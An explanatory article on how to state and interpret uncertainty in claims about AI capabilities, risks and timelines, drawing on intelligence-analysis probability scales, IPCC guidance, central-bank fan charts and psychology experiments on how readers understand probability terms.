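# How to communicate uncertainty about AI capabilities, dangers and timelines

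## Forecasts, predictions and scenarios: what kind of statement is being made

Communicating uncertainty about artificial intelligence (AI) means telling people what AI systems can do, how dangerous they are and when they will reach some level of ability, and how far the evidence supports each claim. People at AI companies, testing institutes, universities, government bodies and news organisations all do this. Their audiences include ministers, investors and students choosing a degree, most of whom cannot examine the evidence themselves.

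Expert opinion on AI timelines changes fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, traced forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at or above human level across most tasks. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median date (the date by which forecasters give a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for a similar milestone, 13 years earlier than the date given in a survey the year before.

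Several other kinds of statement about the future look much like a median date in a headline, but they commit the speaker to different things, and different events would show them wrong.

### One subject, six statements

The phrase "AI that can do a software engineer's job" is too vague to check. It needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that lets people agree on whether the event has happened. Here is an invented one: an AI system passes if, during one month at an ordinary software company, it completes nine in ten of the tasks that a newly hired engineer would get, to the standard the company applies to its own staff. The six statements below, also invented, all concern that trial or the work it represents.

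| Form | Statement |
|---|---|
| Deterministic prediction | An AI system will pass the trial by the end of 2028. |
| Probabilistic forecast | There is a 30% chance that an AI system will pass the trial by the end of 2028. |
| Conditional forecast | If spending on AI chips keeps growing at its present rate, the chance of a pass by the end of 2028 is 40%. |
| Scenario | In spring 2027 a laboratory hands its code to a team of AI agents. Its engineers spend a year correcting them, then stop needing to, and in autumn 2028 the agents pass the trial. |
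| Company target | We aim to have AI write and maintain all our software by the end of 2028. |
| Warning | AI may soon be able to do software engineers' work, and nobody is preparing for it. |

A deterministic prediction says that something will or will not happen and attaches no probability. This one was wrong if 2028 ends without a pass. A prediction can be checked this clearly only if its terms are precise. Seismologists have long had to deal with people who claim to foresee earthquakes, and the US Geological Survey (USGS), in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, requires any prediction to give a date and time, a place and a magnitude. If one is missing, some earthquake will always fit, as with a prediction of a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States within 30 days.

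Some AI forecasts also omit the magnitude of the change they predict. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, as thinking that the title of software engineer would "start to go away" by the end of the year. He gave a date but didn't specify how widely the title would disappear, so a single firm dropping it would arguably make the forecast true. The title of Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, gives no date. Mass replacement in any future year would refute it, but no number of years without mass replacement could confirm it. The essay itself makes a narrower argument about why layoffs do not follow automatically from AI's ability.

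Careful institutions make deterministic predictions too. In a talk included in the National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018), the economist Charles Manski complained of "incredible certitude" in policy analysis. His main example was the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills before the US Congress ten years ahead as single figures, with no measure of uncertainty. Someone who sees only the figure would not know, as the office's analysts do, that it should come with a range.

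A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to a defined event, and no single outcome can refute it unless that probability was 0% or 100%. An event with a 30% chance still happens about three times in ten. But an outcome can favour one forecaster over another. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives a 30% chance of a pass in the trial by the end of 2028, and a bold one gives 90%. If there is no pass by then, the evidence favours the cautious forecaster by seven to one, because they gave that result a 70% chance and the bold forecaster gave it 10%. A pass would favour the bold forecaster by three to one. Scoring rules extend this comparison to many forecasts, using a formula that awards points based on the probability each forecaster gave to what happened.

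A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption is true. Climate scientists call their version a projection, and JRC's *Climate projection*, citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), ties it to assumptions "that may or may not be realized". The 40% in the table assumes that spending on chips keeps growing, so if spending collapses in 2027, the 40% is neither right nor wrong. To work out the overall chance of a pass, readers also need the chance that spending keeps growing and the chance of a pass if it does not. If these are 60% and 15%, the overall chance is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%, which is the plain forecast in the row above. Repeating the 40% without its condition would overstate that forecast by a third.

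A scenario is a story of one way events could go, not necessarily the most likely one. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* requires a scenario to be coherent, internally consistent and plausible, and states that it "is not a forecast". Events that take another course do not refute a scenario, but a contradiction in the story or an impossible step would. Detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable. If a story has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the whole has a 33% chance of happening. Readers easily miss this. Philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, notes that many media outlets reported AI 2027, a scenario with a year in its title, as a sharp prediction.

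A company target states what the company intends to achieve. A missed target shows that the company failed or changed its mind, which is weak evidence about what AI can do in general. The statement was false when made only if the company never intended to meet the target, which might be shown, for instance, by its having set aside no money. Targets and forecasts are hard to tell apart when the speaker has power over the outcome. Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the chief executive of the software company SAP said human software development may soon cease entirely at the company. He worded this as a forecast, but it could also be a target, because he has a large say in whom SAP employs.

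A warning draws attention to a danger so that people will act, and it often includes no number or date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for example, spoke of "immense and grave risks" on a World Economic Forum podcast. If the danger never arrives, the warning may still have been right, because people acted on it or because the danger was real but improbable. In the Forethought essay, Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The mayor is at fault even if the volcano doesn't erupt. To show that a warning was wrong, a critic needs evidence that the danger was too unlikely to justify the precautions, which is hard to argue when the speaker never gave a probability.

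Real remarks rarely fit one row of the table. Asked about software engineering at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said "I think… I don't know… we might be six to twelve months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of the work. This is a probabilistic forecast without a stated probability. Rahul M (2026) quoted the hedges but omitted them from the headline, *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, included the "might" but omitted the "I don't know". Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, called the remark both a "chilling warning" and a "bold prediction". A Davos round-up in Fortune (2026) reported Amodei as saying that software engineers are six to 12 months from being "obsolete". If this refers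 to the same remark, it drops the hedge and changes the subject from what a model can do to what happens to the engineers.

If the window closes in January 2027 with no such model, that will count heavily against Amodei if he meant 90% by "might", but hardly at all if he meant 20%.

The speaker's label doesn't help much in telling forecasts, predictions and scenarios apart. USGS reserves "prediction" for exact statements, while CPUC, California's utilities regulator, reprints an IPCC definition in which "climate prediction" and "climate forecast" are synonyms and usually probabilistic. Looking for the probability, the condition and the date is safer than relying on the label.

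### Probabilities spread over dates

A forecaster who is unsure when the trial will fall can give a probability distribution, which assigns each year a share of the probability, with the shares adding up to 100%. Here is an invented example.

| Year of the first pass | Chance | Chance of a pass by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 14% | 14% |
| 2028 | 16% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
| 2030 | 9% | 51% |
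| Later or never | 49% | |

The modal year, the single year with the highest probability, is 2028, but a forecaster who gives a journalist that year is, by the same numbers, 84% likely to be wrong. The median date falls in 2030, when the running total passes 50%. There is no average date, because the last row may include some probability of "never", which can't be averaged.

A forecast's probabilities change as time passes, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. Suppose 2027 ends without a pass. The 14% assigned to that year is ruled out, so the forecaster divides each remaining probability by 0.86 to make the total 100% again. That gives about 19% for 2028, 14% for 2029, 10% for 2030 and 57% for later or never. The chance of a pass by the end of 2030 has dropped from 51% to 43%, and the median date has moved beyond 2030. The original table already implied this change, although it looks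 like a retreat to an outsider.

Published distributions can have the same lopsided shape. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind AI 2027, gave a distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Forethought, it peaks in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% runs from 2027 to after 2050.

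### Where the uncertainty comes from

Part of the spread in such a table comes from chance, which psychologists call aleatory uncertainty. A war could cut off the supply of chips, or a researcher could happen on a better training method in 2027 rather than 2031. Another part comes from missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. There is presumably already an answer to whether today's methods could pass the trial with more computing power, but nobody knows it. Fox and Ülkümen (2011) describe aleatory uncertainty as a matter of how often something happens across a class of possible outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty as a matter of whether one particular thing is true, which people express with words like "sure" and "confident". *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* argues that people make this distinction intuitively. The distinction is useful in practice because more testing can reduce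 epistemic uncertainty but does much less to reduce uncertainty about events like wars.

People also disagree about words, and no experiment will settle that. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed on what the model did but argued about whether it counted as AGI, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). The effect on forecasts can be large. In a 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap partly to wording and partly to a difference in what was being forecast, since full automation also requires businesses to put the machines to work. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is used in products, and when it affects society. A computer scientist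 who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

Predictions about the software engineer's job show the same slippage. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI "won't" replace engineers, so an AI system could pass the trial tomorrow without refuting them. They hold that deciding what to build and delivering it will resist automation even when AI does the part in between. According to Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026), Cherny later told CNN that software engineering jobs would begin to disappear before the end of 2026. The article also reports that he expects some people to keep the title and do more, such as working with designers and choosing what to build, and that he cannot foresee how long the change will take. It is quite hard to tell how many job losses he is predicting, if any.

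Vague terms can still be useful. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers below can plan sensibly for the cloud even though they couldn't name the exact step at which they enter it. Clearer definitions would not end the argument either, because Sarma and colleagues found substantial disagreement among people who shared a definition and the data.

### Likelihood, confidence, calibration and confidence intervals

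*Likelihood* is how probable someone judges an event to be, and *confidence* is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. A forecaster might give a 50% chance both to heads on a coin that has been tossed thousands of times and to an untested AI model passing a test. The likelihoods are equal, but a single day of testing could change the second estimate substantially.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Nobody has such a record for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented event.

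A *confidence interval* is a range computed from data by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a large pool, the 95% interval for its success rate on the whole pool is roughly 50% to 70%. The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were drawn, not for whether the pool resembles an engineer's actual work. Kokotajlo's range from 2027 to after 2050 describes what he believes, and is not a confidence interval because it does not come from repeated sampling.

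### Ability, danger and arrival

Most public claims about AI concern what a system can do, how dangerous it is, or when something will arrive. Claims about capability describe the present and rest on tests, so the uncertainty is in how well the tests represent real work. Claims about danger also depend on who can get hold of the system, what those people want, and whether the safeguards work. A system can be dangerous well short of AGI, and before most people have access to it. Claims about timing describe the future, and they include all six forms in the table. Forecasters often get their dates by extrapolating from past test results, so any flaw in the tests affects the dates too.

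## How established institutions state likelihood and confidence

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union and its allies "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him a few days after it appeared what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had thought the phrase meant an attack was far less likely. Kent then asked his fellow board members the same question, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

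The board members had agreed on a phrase while disagreeing about whether the attack would happen. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft and an interagency committee had reviewed it, but nobody had noticed. Kent was bothered most that the board members had failed to communicate with each other, let alone with their readers.

### Kent's remedy

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, began by listing eleven phrases and attaching odds to each. They soon gave up, because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and no reader would have recovered them from the words. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and allowed themselves only five grades between impossibility and certainty:

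- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Kent reserved the word "possible" for important matters that are neither certain nor impossible and to which nobody can give odds, such as a decision that a foreign government may not have made yet. His rule was that writers should never add an adjective, as in "serious possibility", which hints at odds without stating them.

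Kent also saw a problem with the lower half of his scale. A 30% chance of something grave deserves a lot of attention, but a reader who sees "improbable" may well stop worrying. He advised writing a few more words about such cases. Warnings about severe but unlikely harms from AI have the same problem.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". He conceded that many readers would take only a general impression from even the most carefully chosen term. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms. Kent eventually dropped the idea of printing his chart at the back of every estimate.

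### Three scales in use today

US intelligence analysts must now use a standard table of likelihood terms. The table is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets out its "probability yardstick" in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The IPCC's rules are in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

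| Directive 203, from ODNI | UK yardstick, from PHIA | IPCC scale, from Mastrandrea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
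| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to a US or British intelligence analyst, but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. At 85%, the IPCC still uses "likely", while the analysts use the next stronger term. The three ranges for "likely" overlap only between 66% and 75%. If a writer uses the word about AI without naming a scale, readers have to guess which range applies.

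The scales also differ in how their ranges fit together. The IPCC's terms overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and "likely" excludes only probabilities below about 66%. The US ranges meet end to end, while the British ranges have gaps between them, and no British term covers an exactly even chance. The British yardstick also includes "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent wanted to abolish, but gives it a numerical range. The UK's military analysts use the yardstick in public updates on the war in Ukraine, and Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability* explains such terms for readers.

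British analysts use words because, according to PHIA, a figure such as 55% would look more precise than its basis, which is rarely quantitative. PHIA also wants to stop analysts from writing only that something "might" happen. Mastrandrea and colleagues, by contrast, prefer a range such as 90–95%, or the whole probability distribution, to any term from their own table when the information is good enough.

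### How the IPCC reaches a confidence level

These scales cover likelihood. Confidence, meaning the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, needs a separate procedure, and the IPCC's is unusually explicit.

A team of authors first judges the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a finding, and labels it limited, medium or robust. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good work point the same way. The team then labels the degree of agreement low, medium or high. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and rises with the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement. No formula converts the two labels into a confidence level, so two teams could assign different levels to the same combination, and each team must publish an account of how it reached its own.

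The square also determines what the authors may say. If evidence is robust and agreement is high, they state a confidence level or a probability. If only one of these holds, they do the same where they can and otherwise give only the two labels, for example "limited evidence, high agreement". If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they always give only the labels.

IPCC authors should also have high or very high confidence in a finding before they attach a likelihood term to it. A sentence that says "likely" without giving a confidence level therefore implies that the evidence is strong. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know, because an even chance is a finding that needs support like any other.

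The guidance also warns that teams tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so it suggests that members write down their own assessments before they talk. This would have quickly exposed the disagreement on Kent's board.

The system has critics. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC special reports, notes complaints that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. *Medium confusion*, a Future Earth commentary, objects to an IPCC summary that put "high confidence" after some general statements, where it seemed to add little more than "we think that". This objection is fair when a statement is too general for anyone to check.

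### Why Directive 203 keeps likelihood and confidence apart

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely," for example, may remember only "high" and "attack".

The ban on stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence grew out of readers' complaints, according to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024. In the early 2000s, US estimates, including the flawed 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, increasingly stated confidence levels without defining them. In 2004 Congress required better statements of uncertainty. Estimates then used more confidence levels, and senior readers asked what they meant, especially when the same sentence also stated a likelihood. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence,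 told those writing the most senior products to state the two separately, and the 2015 directive made this a general rule.

Likelihood and confidence are related even when an analyst states them in separate sentences. In NIU's example, which uses two imaginary countries, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and then report moderate confidence. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and then report low confidence, because an analyst with so little evidence can't justify claiming 95%.

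NIU doubted that the rule had solved much. Agencies still disagreed about what justifies a "high" rating, and analysts seemed to pick "moderate" by default. The British system is more specific. PHIA has analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then add a short statement explaining where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. For AI, how changeable the subject is would count heavily, since a good test of this spring's models may be of little use for judging the autumn's.

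### Fan charts

Central banks forecast numbers such as inflation, so they can show their uncertainty on a chart. The Bank of England began publishing fan charts in 1996. A line shows past inflation, and from the present onwards it spreads into shaded bands. In the version the Bank used for many years, the darkest band covers 30% of the probability at each future date, so inflation should land outside it seven times in ten, even though it looks like the forecast. The next pair of bands, one above and one below, covers another 30%, and so does the outermost pair. The remaining 10% lies outside the fan.

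Outcomes can show whether such bands are too narrow or too wide. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist whose essay on communicating uncertainty is in the National Academy of Sciences collection, describes the test for ranges that run from the 5% point to the 95% point of a forecast. If more than 10% of outcomes fall outside the ranges, the forecasters are overconfident, and if far fewer do, they are underconfident.

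In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at its request. He recommended replacing its fan charts, which he thought had weak foundations and conveyed little to the public, with alternative scenarios. The Bank agreed to act on his recommendations, and in May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its main forecast. Scenarios can be used to explain why inflation might stay high, which the shaded bands of a fan chart cannot show. But unless a scenario has a probability attached, nobody can work out how often it should have come true.

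### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at a summit in 2023, is AI's nearest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They want to help policymakers with what they call the "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

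Bengio and colleagues describe their scope, review process and types of evidence at the start, but they don't define a scale of likelihood or confidence there, and their table of contents lists no section on one. They still write that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, that adoption rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely" remain below 10%, and that risk management will "likely" fail to prevent some incidents. An IPCC author would have had to separate these claims, because the first is a forecast with no date, the second is an estimate about the present, and the third is close to certain.

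Where experts disagree, the report describes each side's view. For example, some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to automation, while others argue that automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The report doesn't give the number of economists on each side. Bengio and colleagues call other questions uncertain, such as whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyberspace. This could mean that specialists disagree, or that they agree nobody knows. The IPCC's labels distinguish between these cases. The first might be "medium evidence, low agreement" and the second "limited evidence, high agreement".

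The executive summary calls three paths plausible for the years to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its current rate, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A later chapter expands these paths into four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the report also includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. The summary, though, gives no probability for any of the three paths. It uses "plausible" as Kent used "possible", and a minister could read the passage as three equal chances. The summary leans a little towards continued improvement, which it calls consistent with current trends. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) had been more direct in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, saying that recent gains suggested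 capabilities were "more likely to continue improving than to plateau".

The same article shows how easily the two scales get mixed up. It reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre assesses "with 95-100% confidence" that AI will make cybercrime more effective by 2027. On the British yardstick, that range means "almost certain", which is a likelihood. British confidence ratings have no percentages, so the centre was probably stating how likely the change was rather than rating the quality of its evidence.

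"Cannot rule out" has a different meaning in AI than in intelligence analysis. A 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, which Fischhoff reproduces in the National Academy of Sciences collection, explained that "we cannot rule out" referred to an unlikely or even remote event with consequences grave enough to mention. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Here the phrase describes what tests failed to show and implies no particular likelihood. It is similarly unclear what likelihood developers' own risk labels imply.

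### A fixed scale when evidence is thin

Much of what policymakers want to know about AI would fall in the weakest square of the IPCC's grid, where evidence is limited and agreement is low. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note that experts disagree on the probability of severe harms and that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. This raises the question of what a calibrated scale could add.

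The experience of Kent's board is the best argument for a defined scale. If two dozen writers and a hundred advisers approve the word "likely" without attaching a range to it, they may each have a different probability in mind. A scale would also let readers compare editions. ODNI requires analysts to say how a judgement differs from the previous one, which is hard if neither was stated in defined terms.

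Fischhoff's essay describes a survey he and colleagues ran in October 2005, which asked experts how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health specialists said around 10%. Technology experts gave higher figures, perhaps because they had seen how worried the specialists were and assumed this meant a high probability. With an expected death rate of 15% among those infected, a 10% chance justified alarm. But press coverage left out the figure, so when no pandemic came, public health officials could look like alarmists. People who warn about AI without giving a probability risk their reputations in the same way.

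One objection to numerical probabilities is that they suggest false precision. The 2007 estimate on Iraq did not use them because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Fischhoff replies that experts who prefer words are putting their own comfort above the needs of decision-makers. His position is stronger, since a wide numerical range can plainly show a lack of rigour.

A harder problem is that a single agreed term can hide a real split among experts. Suppose half the experts put a danger at 5% and half at 75%. The average is 40%, a "realistic possibility" on the British yardstick, but none of the experts believes it. Describing the two camps, as Bengio and colleagues do, is more accurate. Authors at the IPCC and the US agencies also still apply their scales unevenly after years of guidance, and experiments have found that readers may not interpret a term as its table defines it.

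These objections mostly concern likelihood terms and have little force against the IPCC's labels for evidence and agreement, which were designed for cases where a probability would be a guess. Bengio and colleagues already say that some risks have robust empirical evidence while others rest on modelling, laboratory studies and theory, so labelling each main finding would take them little extra work. They could then reserve likelihood terms for events with a resolution criterion. Where experts are split, the spread of their probabilities would be more useful than a word they can all accept.

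### One vague sentence, rewritten

The sentence "There is a serious possibility that AI will soon do software engineers' work" describes a vague event. It can be replaced with the invented trial from the previous section, in which an AI system passes if it completes nine in ten of a newly hired engineer's tasks for a month. In this hypothetical example, the writers put the chance of a pass by the end of 2028 at 30%. Their only evidence is a few tests on tidier tasks, and specialists disagree.

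| Standard | Rewritten statement |
|---|---|
| Kent's scale | An AI system will probably not pass the trial by the end of 2028, but there are about three chances in ten that it will. |
| Directive 203 | It is unlikely that an AI system will pass the trial by the end of 2028. We have low confidence in this judgement, because the available tests use tidier tasks than an engineer's. |
| UK yardstick | It is unlikely that an AI system will pass the trial by the end of 2028. Analytical confidence is low: we have few tests, and the models change every few months. Running the trial at several companies would raise it. |
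| IPCC | Whether an AI system will pass the trial by the end of 2028 depends on how well results on tidy tasks carry over to ordinary work (limited evidence, low agreement). |
| Fan chart | At the end of 2028 the best AI system will complete between 40% and 97% of the trial's tasks, with 90% probability. The darkest band runs from 68% to 87%. |

The fan chart contains the same forecast as the first three rows, because 30% of its probability lies above the pass mark of nine tasks in ten. The IPCC version leaves out the 30%, although the writers have it. A minister who must decide this year whether to pay for retraining programmers would find the US or British wording more useful, as long as they also see the sentence about confidence. Kent's office was once so worried that its tables would be separated from their caveats that it printed a red warning across them.

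## What readers make of stated uncertainty

A table of likelihood terms helps only if readers understand the terms as the table defines them. Psychologists have tested whether they do, mostly with sentences from climate reports and intelligence assessments. Other experiments, on subjects such as unemployment and COVID-19, have tested whether people trust a source less when it admits uncertainty.

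### How readers translate "likely"

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, each containing a term such as "very likely". The volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability each term was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values it could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also click to open the IPCC's table of definitions. The rest saw a numerical range beside each term, which was the IPCC's full range for some volunteers and a narrower range within it for others.

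| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a printed range, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. The wording may be partly to blame, because the researchers had turned several sentences into double negatives, in which something was "unlikely" not to happen. But readers also took the high terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Being able to open the table made little difference. Only 6% of the volunteers who could open it gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those who couldn't. The misreadings had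 no consistent link to people's views on climate change, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain them.

Budescu and other colleagues later ran a similar test in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that readers in every sample took the probabilities to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. His employer, Fordham University, reported that the vast majority read "very likely" in one sentence as around 70%.

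Printing the numerical range beside the probability word helped readers in every country studied, although later accounts disagree about how much. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that consistency with the IPCC's definitions rose from 27% to 40%, while *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a review by Dhami and Mandel, gives a rise from 28% to 54%. Even with the range printed, then, either 60% or 46% of readings were still wrong, depending on the account.

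The IPCC's definitions are part of the problem because they are stricter than ordinary usage. Budescu and colleagues worked out new ranges for four of the terms based on how American respondents ordinarily understood them, then checked those ranges against British and Australian readings of the IPCC's sentences. About 40% of the readings matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

Wintle and colleagues tested the probability terms of Directive 203, the US intelligence standard, on 924 people, about half of them Australian. Participants read sentences from published intelligence reports, and the researchers measured how far each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets, and 32% when readers saw no numbers. Putting the ranges in a linked table, or in a box that appeared when the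 reader hovered over the word, did not substantially improve the overlap. Many readers never look at such aids. In one of Budescu's online surveys, people opened a linked table only one time in eight.

Words such as "unlikely" may be unnecessary when a forecast gives numbers. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), 1,202 people read an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Some read that this was "unlikely", some that there was a 10–40% chance, and some read both. In other versions the outcome was "likely", with a 60–90% chance. Readers' interpretations matched NATO's scale better with the numbers than with the word alone, and adding the word to the numbers did not improve the match.

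### What words convey besides probability

Most people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. Dhami and Mandel call this a "preference paradox" and note that words can also help speakers in ways unrelated to accuracy.

One reason is that words direct attention. "A small chance" makes people think of the event happening, while "unlikely" makes them think of it not happening, even if they would attach similar numbers to both. This may reconcile the Illinois results with Kent's fear that readers stop worrying when they see "improbable", since a reader can overestimate the probability of a disaster and still think mainly about it not happening. In one of the experiments that Dhami and Mandel review, people took more precautions against a climate-related danger when the wording drew attention to the danger occurring. An AI developer who describes a 5% risk as "unlikely"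 rather than "a small chance" therefore influences how cautious readers will be, perhaps without meaning to.

Wording also affects how credible a forecaster seems once the outcome is known. If an event called "unlikely" happens, people judge the forecaster less credible than one who gave it a 20% chance. If it doesn't happen, they can judge the forecaster who wrote "unlikely" more credible. When a forecast looks wrong, forecasters also lose more credibility if they wrote "unlikely, 20%" than if they wrote "20%, unlikely". Someone who expects to make many forecasts about AI, some of which will look wrong, therefore has a reason to put the number first to protect their own credibility.

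A third difficulty arises when readers combine several forecasts. According to Dhami and Mandel, people tend to average numerical forecasts but count each verbal one as further support, so two forecasts of "likely" can leave them more certain than either forecaster was. Two forecasts of 60% are less likely to have this effect. If three AI companies all call a development "likely" on the basis of the same public test results, their agreement adds little evidence, but readers may well treat it as three separate pieces of evidence.

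Ranges also have drawbacks. Some readers take the top or bottom of a range as the most likely value, and so read an uncertain forecast as a definite one. Others take the width as a sign of how sure the forecaster is, although a forecaster who writes only "a 60–80% chance" hasn't said what the width means. Dhami and Mandel conclude that single numbers are best for serious decisions, and that ranges should be used only where a single number would misrepresent the evidence.

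### Trust in the number and trust in the source

People who avoid stating uncertainty often fear that it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In the first, people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Some participants saw only this figure. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". This last version is a hedge without any quantity, unlike a term such as "likely", which at least indicates a degree of probability.

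The table shows the results pooled across the four experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Compared with stating no uncertainty | Numerical range | Hedge without a number |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
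| Trust in the source | −0.03, about zero | −0.21 |

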